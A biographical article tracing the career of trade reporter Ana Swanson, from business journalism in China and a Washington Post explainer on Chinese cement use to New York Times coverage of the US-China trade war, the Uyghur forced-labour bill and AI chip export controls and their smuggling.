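# Ana Swanson: the career of a New York Times trade reporter

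## From China to The Washington Post, 2004–2017

Ana Swanson is an American journalist who writes about trade and international economics for The New York Times from Washington. Her coverage has come to include American limits on selling China AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. A tariff is a tax that importers pay on goods from abroad. An export control is a government rule that bars the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it.

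Swanson received her first degree, in cultural anthropology, from Northwestern University in 2004. She then spent eight years in China, learning Mandarin and writing about business and economics. From 2011 to 2013 she was editor-in-chief of China Economic Review, a magazine in Shanghai. These dates come from *NYTimes hires Swanson to cover trade* (Roush, 2017), a short notice on a website that tracks business journalists' job changes. If her eight years in China were continuous and ended when she left the editorship, she arrived in about 2005.

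After Shanghai, she moved to Washington for a master's degree in international relations at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS), focusing on China and international economics. She also worked as an editor of the South Asia Channel at Foreign Policy, a magazine on international affairs. It is unclear which came first. Roush places the degree straight after the Shanghai job and mentions Foreign Policy only as one of the places she freelanced for. Her speaker biography at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby, lists the editing job before her time at The Washington Post but dates neither the job nor the degree. She was writing for the Post by March 2015, so the Foreign Policy job most likely fell between 2013 and then, and it may well have overlapped with her studies. *Ana Swanson*, a page from UC San Diego, which hosted her, lists the same posts in nearly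 the same words as the Chamber's biography. The two probably derive from one text and shouldn't count as independent sources.

She kept up her connection with China after the move. She was a founding vice president of the International China Journalists Association, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, and was still helping to run it in 2017. She also freelanced for outlets including The Atlantic, CNN and Forbes, and contributed regularly to Marketplace, American Public Media's business programme.

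In 2013 the Society of Publishers in Asia, which runs annual prizes for journalism in the region, gave the magazine China Economic Review an honorable mention for explanatory reporting, but two of the society's pages differ on which article received it. Its winners' list, *SOPA 2013 Awards for Editorial Excellence* (2013), names "Awash in cash", by "Ana Swanson and CER staff", and includes the judges' comment that the piece explained a complex topic clearly. Its finalists' page, *SOPA Announces Awards for Editorial Excellence Finalists* (2013), puts "Honorable mention" next to another of the magazine's articles, "Fuel to the Fire", and lists "Awash in cash" as an ordinary finalist.

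The winners' list is better evidence than the finalists' page because it names the recipients and includes the judges' comment on each entry. The finalists' page lists only titles, and it would be easy to mix up two neighbouring entries from the same magazine. The competition was also narrower than the prize's name suggests. Bloomberg News and The Associated Press won their honours in a separate group. Swanson's group had three finalists, two of them from China Economic Review. The third, Discovery Channel Magazine, won the main award with a feature on viruses, so the mention could only go to her magazine.

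### Wonkblog after Klein

In March 2015, Swanson was writing for "Know More and Wonkblog" at the Post, according to the tagline on one of her articles, as reproduced by a blogger. None of her biographies gives the date she started at the paper.

Wonkblog was the Post's blog on economic and domestic policy, known for explaining policy with data. Ezra Klein started it in 2011 as a solo project and had a staff of five by early 2013. Know More was a lighter offshoot that Klein ran with the reporter Dylan Matthews. At its launch, Adweek's *Does WaPo's "Know More" Blog Represent the New Journalism?* described how a visitor clicked on an image, a graph or a tweet and then chose "No More" or "Know More". The blog was meant to spread on social media through strong visuals on both serious and trivial subjects.

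Klein and Matthews left in January 2014, together with Melissa Bell, for the venture that became Vox. In a staff memo reprinted as *Morning Must-Read*, Schneider, Cho and Garcia-Ruiz (2014) called Know More "an instant hit" and credited Matthews with launching it. The Post kept both Know More and Wonkblog, which were popular, after the people who invented them left. That March, the journalism institute Poynter (2014) reported that Ryan McCarthy would leave Reuters to oversee Wonkblog and would also help Jim Tankersley with a new, still unnamed group of writers and data specialists.

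In January 2015 the Post merged Storyline, another of its policy-reporting ventures, into Wonkblog. Schneider, an editor, argued that this would make the paper's policy reporting easier for readers to find. Andrew Beaujon (2015), of Washingtonian magazine, thought it looked like a rare contraction at a paper that had added more than 100 newsroom employees since Jeff Bezos bought it in 2013. By the time of Swanson's tagline, Wonkblog had changed from one columnist's blog with helpers into a general outlet for the Post's policy writing, at a paper looking for a bigger national and international audience.

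### The cement article

Her best-documented piece from this period is about cement. Bill Gates had repeated a statistic that China used more cement in three years than the United States did in the twentieth century, and it had spread widely enough to inspire haiku. In *How China used more cement in 3 years than the U.S. did*, Swanson (2015) investigated whether this could be true and, if so, how.

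Gates took the cement statistic from the historian Vaclav Smil, who had based his estimates on data from the U.S. Geological Survey. Swanson went back to the Survey's figures, which show that the United States used about 4.4 billion metric tons of cement in the 20th century. For China she used data from International Cement Review, a London industry publication. Those figures total about 6.4 billion metric tons for 2011 through 2013, or about 1.45 times the American total.

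She also had a cross-check from Hendrik van Oss, a mineral commodity specialist at the Survey, who put Chinese consumption in 2010–12 at about 140 percent of American consumption in 1900–99. His three years start one year earlier than hers, and Chinese consumption was growing, so a slightly lower ratio is expected. ForConstructionPros' *China Has Used 6.6 gigatons of Cement in Three Years*, which points to a Wired piece by Rhett Allain, cites the Survey for different totals of 6.6 gigatons for China and 4.5 for the United States, a ratio of 1.47. The claim holds with either pair of totals.

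Swanson began her explanation with China's cities. More than 20 million Chinese people were moving to cities every year. Less than a fifth of the population lived in cities in 1978, and the share would be 60 percent by 2020. By some estimates, half of China's infrastructure dated from after 2000. The Pearl River Delta, the manufacturing region across from Hong Kong, had 42 million inhabitants in 2010. China also had many smaller cities that few foreigners could name. In 2009, it had 221 cities of more than a million people, compared with 35 in Europe.

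Population is a less obvious part of the answer. China has only about four times as many people as the United States, but the American total built up over a hundred years, for most of which the country was far smaller. According to a Goldman Sachs note that Swanson cited, China's population today is nine times the US population in 1950 and 15 times that in the early twentieth century.

World output of steel and cement was about equal in 1950, but over the next sixty years steel output grew eightfold and cement output 25-fold. China is also short of timber, so many people there live in concrete blocks, while many Americans live in wooden houses. The Chinese cement industry was larger than it should have been. Many producers were state-owned, with official support and cheap capital, and had expanded without much regard for quality or profit. Swanson named aluminum, steel and shipbuilding as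 state-owned industries with the same overcapacity.

The article does not weigh these causes against one another, but a rough estimate is possible from its figures. China's yearly use in 2011–13 was about 48 times the American yearly average for the century. If the American population of 1950 stands in for the whole century, population accounts for a factor of nine, which leaves a factor of a little over five for urbanisation, materials and overcapacity combined. Per head, China used about a sixth as much in three years as the United States did in a hundred. This is much less startling than the headline but still a very fast rate of building.

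Swanson reported Gates's argument that materials matter to the poorest people because concrete floors improve sanitation and paved roads get vegetables to market and children to school. But about a third of the cement China used was, according to Goldman Sachs, of a low grade that other countries wouldn't use, and some of the buildings might need replacing in 20 or 30 years. Cement plants worldwide produced around 5 percent of carbon emissions, and more than half of their capacity was in China. The article closes with the waste under top-down planning and the environmental damage. A reporter can draw such conclusions in an explainer but would usually leave them to a quoted source in a straight news report.

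The Independent, in Britain, published the piece as *How did China use more cement between 2011 and 2013* (Swanson, 2015), a day after the date on the American text. This was syndication, in which one outlet republishes another's article under licence, often with a new headline and a later date, so one article can look like two. The republished version can also be shorter. The British one omits van Oss, International Cement Review and the historical population comparison, so it gives no named source for the 6.4 gigatons and leaves out what is, by the rough sum above, the largest single part of the explanation.

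Some years later, Hannah Ritchie, a data scientist who writes about the environment, returned to the statistic in *China uses as much cement in two years as the US did*, because she distrusts numbers that go viral. She used Geological Survey data for both countries. The United States produced 4.2 billion tonnes of cement from 1900 to 1999 and consumed 4.4 billion. China produced 4.9 billion tonnes in two years, with 2.4 billion in 2020 and 2.5 billion in 2021. Ritchie also checked trade data and found that China exported only around 5 million tonnes a year, so its consumption was practically the same as its production. China therefore needed only two years to match the American total, rather than the three in the headline.

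The change is smaller than it sounds, because at the pace of 2011–13, two years of Chinese use already came to almost 4.3 gigatons, just short of the American total for the twentieth century. Ritchie's check is not wholly independent of Swanson's, since both take the American total from the Survey. The Chinese figures are firmer because those from a trade publication and the Survey agree for the early 2010s, and Ritchie's later figures are in line with both. Ritchie's estimate that cement produces about 4.5 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions is close to the 5 percent in the 2015 article.

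Swanson's export figure is also relevant to her later reporting. China exports about 0.2 percent of its cement, so any surplus stays mostly in the country. Steel and aluminum are widely traded, and when a country makes too much of them, producers elsewhere have to compete with the surplus.

### Prizes, and the move to trade

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography lists two more awards from these years, and the organisers' list of winners confirms one of them. Information is Beautiful Awards' *2015* (2015) lists Weiyi (Dawn) Cai and Swanson as silver winners for "What's across the Ocean from You When You're at the Beach", which the Post published. The Kantar Information is Beautiful Awards were a competition for charts, maps and other graphics. The biography fairly describes the prize as "for data visualization", but the awards had a separate category of that name. Cai and Swanson won in Mini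 and Mobile Visualization, behind Eleanor Lutz's "How To Build A Human" and ahead of a Quartz map of the words Americans use for their male friends. The beach graphic sounds much like Know More, with one picture and one question on a light subject.

The other is an Edward R. Murrow Award, which the biography says was for writing on a video. The Radio Television Digital News Association gives these awards for electronic journalism. In 2016 the Post won the national award for Writing among large online news organisations, along with awards for Continuing Coverage and Overall Excellence. *RTDNA Announces Winners of the 2016 National Edward R. Murrow Awards*, carried by the National Association of Broadcasters (2016), lists winners by organisation and does not name the Post's reporters or the winning work. The Writing award fits her employer and the biography's description, and the year is plausible,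 but linking it to her is a guess, especially since the association also gives regional Murrows, so the claim that she won one rests on the biography.

By the summer of 2017 her job had changed. Roush described her that August as covering trade, the Federal Reserve (the American central bank) and the economy for the Post, and did not mention Know More or Wonkblog. An explainer can start from any odd statistic and can usually wait a week, but a reporter on the Federal Reserve or trade has to keep up with institutions that make decisions on their own schedule, and needs sources inside or near them. Her Mandarin, years of business reporting in China and degree in international economics suited her unusually well to covering trade, which The Times hired her to do starting September 11, 2017.

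## Tariffs, supply chains and forced labour at The New York Times, 2017–2021

The Times announced on August 8, 2017 that Swanson would cover trade from its Washington bureau, which was adding to its economics staff. Four days before she arrived that September, the paper named Deborah Solomon, who had spent 15 years at The Wall Street Journal, to run its Washington economics coverage (Roush, 2017, *NY Times hires Solomon as economics editor*).

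A trade reporter in Washington covers many institutions. The president can order many tariffs on his own. The U.S. Trade Representative negotiates for him and lists the goods to tax, and the Commerce Department investigates whether imports threaten national security. Congress votes on trade agreements and can ban imports. Companies pay the tariffs and lobby over them, and foreign governments retaliate. For most of Swanson's first three years on the beat, the others were reacting to President Donald Trump, who had campaigned in 2016 on a promise to get tough on China.

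### Steel first, then China

On March 1, 2018, Trump announced tariffs of 25 percent on steel and 10 percent on aluminum. Swanson discussed them the next day on Marketplace with Sudeep Reddy of Politico. According to the host's summary in *Are we moving away from a global free market?* (Ryssdal, 2018), they covered where the talk of tariffs had come from, whether allies would retaliate, and what would happen to trade deals such as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

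When Trump signed the tariff order on March 8, he spared Canada and Mexico for the time being while he pressed them for a better NAFTA deal, The Washington Times (2018) reported. He justified the tariffs on national security grounds and overrode objections from his own party. The tariffs were to take effect on March 23.

The day after the signing, Swanson appeared on the public radio news programme The Takeaway, in a WNYC segment called *Trump's Tariffs* about whether the metals tariffs were a prelude to something bigger against China. Bigger tariffs followed on June 15, when Trump announced a 25 percent tariff on $50 billion of Chinese imports and Beijing responded within hours, according to *US and China announce new tariffs in escalation of trade war* (Lynch and Rauhala, 2018). Three days later he told the Trade Representative to choose another $200 billion of goods for a 10 percent tariff.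 He threatened to add a further $200 billion if China retaliated, Fortune (2018) reported.

The tariffs on the first $34 billion of goods took effect on July 6, and Swanson explained them to a general audience on PBS News Hour the next day. She talked mostly about who would bear the cost. China had aimed its own tariffs at soybeans, pork, airplanes and cars to cause the most pain in places that supported the president. Farmers were already losing money because the threat of tariffs alone had pushed soybean prices down.

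American shoppers would feel the tariffs less at first, because the administration had kept the kind of thing people buy at Walmart off the list and had taxed intermediate goods, the parts and materials that American factories use to make other products. A factory that imports a $100 part at a 25 percent tariff pays $125 and has to either absorb the difference or raise its prices. Swanson expected small and medium-sized manufacturers to suffer most in the short run. She added that manufacturers she had been talking to planned to pass on some of the cost, which could not be known from the tariff rate alone.

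She also thought escalation might be more likely than a settlement, because no talks were under way and both governments had promised to respond to the other's next move. On September 17 the administration announced the tariffs on the further $200 billion of goods, so the protection for shoppers that Swanson had described in July lasted less than three months. *Chinese-Made Air Conditioners, Food, Furniture, and Toys Part of Trump’s $200 Billion* (Fleishman, 2018) described a list of several hundred items that included boats and television sets.

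WNYC's page of her radio appearances also lists a segment from late July 2018 about Wayne Fredericks, a farmer who noticed a change in his profits less than a month after China put a 25 percent tariff on American soybeans. Another segment, from March 2019, covered the growing trade deficit (the amount by which a country's imports exceed its exports) and explained why it isn't necessarily a bad thing, although Trump treated it as a measure of what the country was losing.

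### The summer of 2019

In April 2019, as Trump signalled that a deal with China might be close, Swanson returned to The Takeaway to discuss whether it was, in WNYC's *A Year of Trade Wars*. The two sides failed to agree in May. The tariff on the $200 billion list rose from 10 to 25 percent, and on August 1 Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on another $300 billion of goods. Policy Punchline's *Where is the U.S.-China Trade War Headed Next?* recounts these events and adds that on August 5 the United States formally declared China a currency manipulator, meaning a country that holds its currency down to make its exports cheaper.

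The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) posted a long extract from Swanson's article on the August announcement on its website that September. The extract is undated, but it describes market falls on "Friday" after newly threatened tariffs, so she most likely wrote it around August 2. She reported that the new tariffs would extend American levies to everything the country bought from China, which came to $539.7 billion in 2018. The rounds announced up to then, of $50 billion, $200 billion and $300 billion, add up to $550 billion, which is close to that figure.

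China could not match the American tariffs because it bought far less from the United States than it sold there, and would run out of imports to tax long before Washington did. Swanson reported that it was therefore unclear how Beijing would carry out its promise to retaliate.

The article also reviewed Trump's other trade fights. His replacement for NAFTA was stuck in Congress. The threat of tariffs on cars had not yet led Japan or Europe to sign a deal, and the European Union, India and Turkey had all put retaliatory tariffs on American products. The president and his advisers insisted that the strategy was necessary to confront China's record of unfair trade practices. To show the costs, Swanson cited that Friday's markets, where the Nasdaq index fell 1.3 percent and the yield on ten-year government bonds dropped to 1.85 percent, its lowest since 2016. Yields fall when investors crowd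 into safe assets, so traders see such a drop as a sign of pessimism about the economy. A single day's trading is weak evidence of economic damage, though, and share prices often recover from falls of this size.

### Phase One

Trump signed the first-stage agreement with China, known as "Phase One", on January 15, 2020. Swanson and her Times colleague Alan Rappeport reported on the signing in *Trump signs China trade deal, putting economic conflict on pause* (2020), which the Bangladeshi site bdnews24.com republished the next day.

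China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods and services by the end of 2021. It also agreed to open its markets further to American beef, poultry, biotechnology and financial services, and to stop making foreign companies hand over technology as a condition of doing business there. Both countries pledged not to devalue their currencies to help their exporters. In return, Trump lowered the rate on the tariffs he had imposed the previous September and held off on new ones.

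He kept most of the existing tariffs. They still applied to $360 billion of Chinese goods, or 65 percent of American imports from China, according to Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics. China was still taxing 57 percent of its imports from the United States. The average American tariff was now higher than that of any other advanced country, and higher than those of China, India and Turkey.

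Swanson and Rappeport explained why the trade agreement was unusual. Most deals lower barriers and let buyers decide what to purchase, but this one left a record level of tariffs in place and set a sum that China "shall ensure" it spends. Economists call this managed trade, and Washington had long criticised China for it. Daniel Price, a former official under George W. Bush, argued in the article that promising to buy a fixed amount gives the Chinese government more control over the economy, because it has to get its companies to do the buying. The administration had said it wanted the opposite. Supporters answered that earlier, more orthodox deals had let companies move jobs abroad.

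Critics from both parties objected mainly to what the agreement left out. It did little about China's subsidies to industries such as steel and solar energy. Swanson had described the surplus from similar state-backed producers in her cement article. China had also refused to promise not to hack American companies, arguing that hacking wasn't a trade matter. Trump said a second phase would cover some of this and that he would then remove all the tariffs, but he had already pushed its deadline past the November election. Wendy Cutler, who had negotiated trade pacts for the Obama administration, called the gains "meaningful, but modest."

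The two reporters wrote in their own voice that the victories had come "at a heavy price", citing higher prices, delayed investment, slower global growth, and layoffs at Deere and Caterpillar. The companies only partly blamed the trade war for the layoffs, which are therefore weaker support for the statement than they first appear.

Swanson and Rappeport wrote in the article that the purchase commitment all but guaranteed an export boom in the run-up to the election. The boom never came, and China fell far short of the extra $200 billion in purchases. The pandemic was part of the reason, but the article's own sources had given grounds for doubt. The American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, for example, was worried about loopholes because the two governments had not immediately released the Chinese text.

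People with opposite interests in the trade war praised her coverage of it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the tariffs, introduced its 2019 extract from one of her articles as a "fair assessment", while misspelling her first name. The article quotes the Chamber's own head of international affairs attacking the tariffs, so the Chamber was not a disinterested reviewer. On the day of the Phase One signing, Michael Pillsbury, an outside adviser on China who supported the deal, told reporters at the White House that the coverage by Swanson, Jeff Mason of Reuters and Bob Davis of The Wall Street Journal had been "really quite accurate" over the past 18 months (The American Presidency Project, *Remarks to Reporters After Signing the United States-China Phase One Trade Agreement*, 2020). Pillsbury had reason to be kind to the press he was addressing, but he was also close enough to the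 talks to judge whether the coverage was accurate.

Bown, whose counts she and Rappeport had used, thanked Swanson in the acknowledgements of a paper on the trade war as one of 18 people he had consulted, several of them journalists. Economists and reporters were evidently sharing information as the trade war developed.

### The Xinjiang bill

Later in 2020 Swanson reported on the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, a bill to ban US imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang rather than tax them as a tariff would. The Chinese government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, a region in the country's far west. The House of Representatives passed the bill in September 2020 by 406 votes to 3.

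Swanson (2020), in *Apple, Nike and Coca-Cola among companies reportedly lobbying Congress to weaken Uyghur*, reported that some of the world's best-known companies were trying to soften a bill on forced labor in Xinjiang. That title comes from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which posted an extract. The Times ran the article on November 29, under her byline alone, as "Nike and Coca-Cola Lobby Against Xinjiang Forced Labor Bill". The Washington Post had already reported on Apple's lobbying.

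The bill would reverse the burden of proof. Customs officials would presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involved forced labour unless the importer showed otherwise. The bill also targeted programmes that send Muslims from poor areas to factories elsewhere in China, which human rights groups say are often coercive. Companies would have to disclose their ties to Xinjiang to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Xinjiang produces cotton, sugar, tomatoes and polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, so the presumption would affect many ordinary supply chains. A trade lawyer told Swanson that a company could take months to clear its name.

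Her evidence differed from company to company. For Nike and Coca-Cola she had lobbying disclosures, which the Deccan Herald's republished text gives in full. From January to September 2020, Nike spent $920,000 on in-house lobbying and Coca-Cola spent $4.68 million. Nike also paid outside firms more than $400,000. These sums cover everything the companies lobbied on, which in Nike's case included taxes, climate change and grants for physical education, so the amounts spent on the bill may be much smaller. The forms also don't show what a company asked for, so the claim that Nike and Coca-Cola wanted a weaker bill rests on congressional aides and other people whom Swanson did not name.

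The evidence about Apple was stronger because The Times had seen a document with Apple's suggested edits to the bill. Apple wanted longer deadlines and wanted some supply-chain information to go to congressional committees instead of the public. It also wanted the bill to require that Chinese entities be "designated by the United States government" as helping to surveil or detain Muslim minorities. The last edit would presumably have exempted any supplier the government had not yet named.

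All three companies objected. Apple said that it supported the bill and wanted it to become law, and that an investigation that year had found no forced labour on its production lines. Nike said it had held "constructive discussions" with congressional staff and had not lobbied against anything. It also said that it did not source from Xinjiang, and that an audit had confirmed that no workers from the region remained at a factory in Qingdao that makes its shoes. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a research centre, had counted about 800 Uyghur workers there at the end of 2019. Both statements can be true if the workers left early in 2020. Coca-Cola said that the Xinjiang plant supplying sugar to a local bottler had passed an audit in 2019. That audit is weak evidence because, as Swanson noted, auditors had limited access to the region.

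Nike and Coca-Cola repeated their denials to The Takeaway when Swanson went on the programme to discuss the article. Apple had not yet answered the programme's request for comment. Coca-Cola added that it imported nothing into the United States from Xinjiang or from COFCO, the sugar supplier's parent company. This is a fair response to the import ban, which would not apply to sugar in drinks bottled and sold in China, but it does not address the disclosure rule.

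Asked how Nike's denial squared with her reporting, Swanson said on WNYC that companies quibble over the words "lobbying against". She said the records clearly showed heavy lobbying on the bill and her sources described it as an effort to water the bill down, but "it might depend a little bit on your perspective." Apple's defenders, she said, argued that its edits would make the bill more realistic. Her answer partly concedes that the headline was imprecise, because "Lobby Against" suggests that the companies wanted to kill the bill, while her article reported only that they wanted to change it. The article's opening sentence, which says they lobbied "to weaken" the bill, is a better summary.

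She said in the rest of the interview that companies do this quietly because criticising Beijing could hurt them in China and opposing a law against forced labour would look terrible at home. If the bill passed, she expected some companies to split their supply chains, sourcing goods for America from places free of forced labour while their existing Chinese factories kept supplying other countries. These companies would comply with the law without doing much for the workers in Xinjiang.

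The article gave campaigners an issue to raise with companies. In February 2021 an alliance of campaign groups wrote to 17 companies, including Apple, Nike and Coca-Cola, and demanded that they state their position on the bill, according to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Coalition demands companies to disclose lobbying against Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* (2021). Swanson had told The Takeaway that the bill stood a good chance in the Senate and that either Trump or Joe Biden, the president-elect, could sign it. The Senate let the 2020 bill lapse, but Biden signed a new version in December 2021, and its ban on imports took effect the following June.

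## AI chips, China and the second Trump trade war, 2022–2026

Swanson kept reporting on forced labour in the months before the ban on Xinjiang goods took effect in June 2022. The Japan Times's page of her syndicated articles lists one from April on tainted Chinese supply chains and another from June on car batteries. She was also covering other trade rules, prompted by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In early June she reported that Russia had used Western technology against Ukraine, and that its dependence on that technology gave the United States and its allies leverage.

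The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which decides on export licences, also handled the investigation behind the steel tariffs. Swanson had covered those tariffs since 2018, so she already had reason to know the bureau's work. On October 4, 2022, The Japan Times ran her report that the Biden administration was about to restrict Chinese companies' access to technology for high-performance computing. The Commerce Department announced the export controls three days later.

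### The October 2022 rules

Swanson (2022) reported in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology* that experts regarded the rules as the broadest export controls in a decade. The rules were similar to those the first Trump administration had used against one company, the telecoms giant Huawei, but affected dozens of Chinese firms.

Companies now needed a licence to send China advanced computing chips or the equipment for making them, and the government said it would refuse most applications. It would consider some shipments to plants in China run by American or allied companies case by case. The chips were mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they perform many calculations at once.

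Factories in Asia make most advanced chips, so the Commerce Department used its foreign direct product rule to extend the controls beyond exports from the United States. The rule required a licence for any chip intended for AI or supercomputing in China if its maker used American technology, software or machinery, wherever the factory was. It therefore covered chips from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, which uses American technology in production. In her full report for The New York Times, Swanson called the rule perhaps the most significant part of the package. A second version covered a wider range of foreign-made products bound for 28 Chinese companies, including the AI company SenseTime. The package also restricted US citizens from helping China develop advanced chips.

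Officials gave two reasons for restricting chip exports to China. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, wanted to keep technology with military uses from China's armed forces and security services. Chinese military programmes use supercomputers to model nuclear blasts and guide hypersonic weapons, and the authorities use them to watch dissidents and minorities. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had argued a month earlier that staying a few generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. His argument supports keeping the chips from China generally, not just from particular users.

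Officials told reporters that the rules would not have a broad commercial impact on private Chinese businesses. But industry executives told Swanson that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and companies working on self-driving cars and gene sequencing relied on the American chips being restricted.

She quoted critics on both sides. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research centre, thought the rules too weak because the government could still grant licences. "If you want to stop it, you can just stop it," he said. Some executives and analysts thought that cutting China off would push it to develop its own chips faster and would hand American sales to foreign competitors unless other countries joined in. Kevin Wolf, who had led export control work in the Obama administration, expected the rules to work well in the short and medium term but said their later effect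 would depend on the allies. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy accused Washington of trying to hold back developing countries.

Swanson wrote in her own voice that the United States was trying to establish a "stranglehold" on technology essential to China's ambitions. This is strong language for a news report, but it is hard to call unfair, since the officials behind the policy wanted the largest possible lead. A site that tracks changes to news articles recorded two versions of the article about four hours apart. According to the earlier version, Chinese military drills and Beijing's alignment with Moscow helped to "extinguish any good will for China in Washington". The later version kept only the milder point that these events strengthened the case for regulation.

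### Subsidies with conditions

Washington was also paying companies to make more chips in America while it restricted what China could buy. The CHIPS Act, which Biden signed in August 2022, included $39 billion for chip factories. Swanson covered the conditions on that money early on, in *Congress Is Giving Billions To The Chip Industry. Strings Are Attached*.

In February 2023, the administration added more conditions for companies seeking the money. They would have to ensure that their workers could find affordable child care, hold back from share buybacks and give the government part of some unusually high profits, according to The New York Times' *Biden's Semiconductor Plan Flexes the Power of the Federal Government* (2023). The newspaper described this as an aggressive attempt to bend corporate behaviour to the government's economic and security aims. A blog reposted the article's opening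 without a byline, so the repost is weaker evidence of Swanson's own work than the articles under her name. Republican senators objected to the child care requirement and the encouragement of union labour, accusing the administration of using the factory money to promote "woke" ideas, according to The Associated Press' *Biden's chips incentives attacked as ‘woke’ by Republican senators* (Boak and Freking, 2023).

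Another condition tied the subsidies to the export controls. In September 2023 Swanson reported on final rules, which took some account of the industry's views, to stop companies that took the money from carrying out certain expansions, partnerships and research in China. The industry cared because, as she had reported that July, chip companies around the world were trying to keep doing business with both the United States and China as the two countries grew further apart. In October she wrote about the lithography machines that print circuits on chips, which the Dutch company ASML makes and which cost many millions of dollars each. These machines mattered to the controls as much as the chips did, because a country that cannot buy the best of them will struggle to make its own advanced chips.

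### A chip design that anyone can download

The controls work by withholding something that China cannot easily get elsewhere. RISC-V is hard to withhold because anyone can download it for free. It came out of a university laboratory in California and provides a common language for designing processors, including those in phones and Wi-Fi routers. Chinese companies and government institutions had adopted it in the hope of matching American chip design.

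Slashdot's *The Next Front in the US-China Battle Over Chips* quotes at length from the January 2024 Times article on the dispute, again without a byline. In December 2023, a House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had asked for a government study of the risks. Lawmakers and their aides had also discussed barring US citizens from helping China with RISC-V, which would have extended a restriction already in the October 2022 rules. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Chinese Communist Party was already trying to use RISC-V to undermine American controls. Biden administration officials shared some of the concern but were wary of the complications of regulating the design.

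Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Times that Arm, a British company that sells a competing technology, had lobbied officials to consider restrictions. Arm stood to gain from them, which is a reason to check who was raising the security concern, though the concern could still be valid. RISC-V's supporters also have a stake. Krste Asanovic, one of its founders, called the idea of controlling a free online standard "illogical" in KSJD's *Amid U.S.-China chip rivalry, open standard designers warn* (2026), a broadcast of an NPR report. He argued that China would create its own open standard, as others had done many times. The RISC-V Foundation had by then moved its legal registration to Switzerland to signal neutrality.

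The argument is persuasive about the standard itself but less so about skilled American engineers, because a government can restrict their help even when the documents they work from are public.

### The Shenzhen market

For her most substantial article on the controls, Swanson investigated whether they were working, reporting from Shenzhen, Beijing and Washington while her colleague Claire Fu reported from Seoul. *With Smugglers and Front Companies, China Is Skirting American A.I. Bans* (Swanson and Fu, 2024), published on August 4, described an active trade in restricted chips.

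Swanson, who had learned Mandarin during her years in China, visited a half-mile-long electronics market. One vendor offered to deliver restricted chips in two weeks. Another said that companies ordered 200 or 300 from him at a time. A third business owner said he had recently shipped servers containing more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to mainland China. He showed the reporters photographs and a message about a delivery in April for $103 million.

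The vendors' statements alone would be weak evidence, because vendors have reason to exaggerate what they can supply. Swanson and Fu also interviewed more than 85 current and former American officials, executives and analysts, and reviewed corporate records. Procurement documents showed that more than a dozen state-affiliated organisations had bought restricted chips. C4ADS, a Washington research group, reviewed over 100,000 such documents for the investigation and counts 12 buyers. The reporters presumably found others, since The Times credited both them and the group with uncovering documents. C4ADS says it wants to undermine China's access to technology used for surveillance, so it was not a neutral partner, but the documents are public, so others can check them.

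The reporters found evidence of military use in university studies, which showed that Nvidia chips and other American technology had aided Chinese research into nuclear weapons and torpedoes, among other applications. Such studies show how researchers used the chips but provide little evidence about whether the chips improved any weapon.

Nvidia replied that it complied with all American export controls and expected its customers to do the same. A spokesman, John Rizzo, said the company could not track products after their sale but would act if it found a customer breaking the rules. Swanson and Fu reported no evidence that the banned chips in the markets had come directly from Nvidia. They also wrote that the bans had made AI development harder and more expensive for China. American officials defended the bans as necessary but admitted that enforcing them tested the limits of their powers.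 Some executives feared that Chinese competitors would gain from the bans.

Swanson gave more detail later that month in a Marketplace interview, *Inside China's “superchip” black market* (2024). Asked whether the chips were genuine, she said experts thought large-scale counterfeiting would be very difficult, though some chips might be older, refurbished models. She also said the vast majority of the chips Nvidia had sent to China went to civilian uses such as organising social media feeds and choosing advertisements. A reader of the article's opening, which mentions nuclear weapons and torpedoes, could easily miss this. She attributed the weak enforcement partly to the responsible bureau's small budget. It totalled about $200 million, the price of two fighter jets, while a single deal in Shenzhen could be worth half that.

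The reporters wrote that the scale of the trade was unclear, and later evidence suggests it was much larger than the transactions they could describe. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has since tried to estimate the total, American prosecutors accused employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, that case alone is about 24 times the size of the $103 million deal.

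### Trump changes course on chips

By the time Trump won the 2024 election, other journalists and researchers also wanted to discuss AI policy with Swanson. That December, she discussed what the new administration would do on The AI Policy Podcast with Neil Chilson, Kara Frederick and Brandon Pugh, all from policy institutes.

In April 2025 the White House tightened the controls by restricting sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip that the company had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and of a rival chip from AMD. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia put its own cost from the restrictions at $5.5 billion and that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump to reverse the decision. Trump reversed it three months later.

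Swanson's July 20 article on the reversal, *As Trump courts a more assertive Beijing, China hawks are losing out* (2025), reported that relaxing the chip controls had been one of China's biggest requests in recent years. "China hawks" are officials and advisers who favour a hard line on Beijing. The April ban had come alongside tariffs of more than 100 percent, and China had responded by restricting exports of minerals and magnets that American carmakers and defence manufacturers needed, according to her text in The Japan Times (2025). In 2019 she had reported that China would run out of American imports to tax long before Washington ran out of Chinese ones, but by 2025 Beijing had found a better way to retaliate by restricting its own exports.

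She linked the softer line to the president's hope of visiting China. Morgan and Burgess, in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*, also suspected that the hawks were losing influence, but to advisers closer to the technology industry. Both explanations can be true, as can the simpler one that American factories needed the magnets.

The sales could also be defended on security grounds. Todd Young, a Republican senator, told Semafor that he did not want China to have chips close to the leading edge but worried that blocking them would let Huawei step in with its own. In 2022 Swanson had quoted executives making nearly the same argument against Biden's rules.

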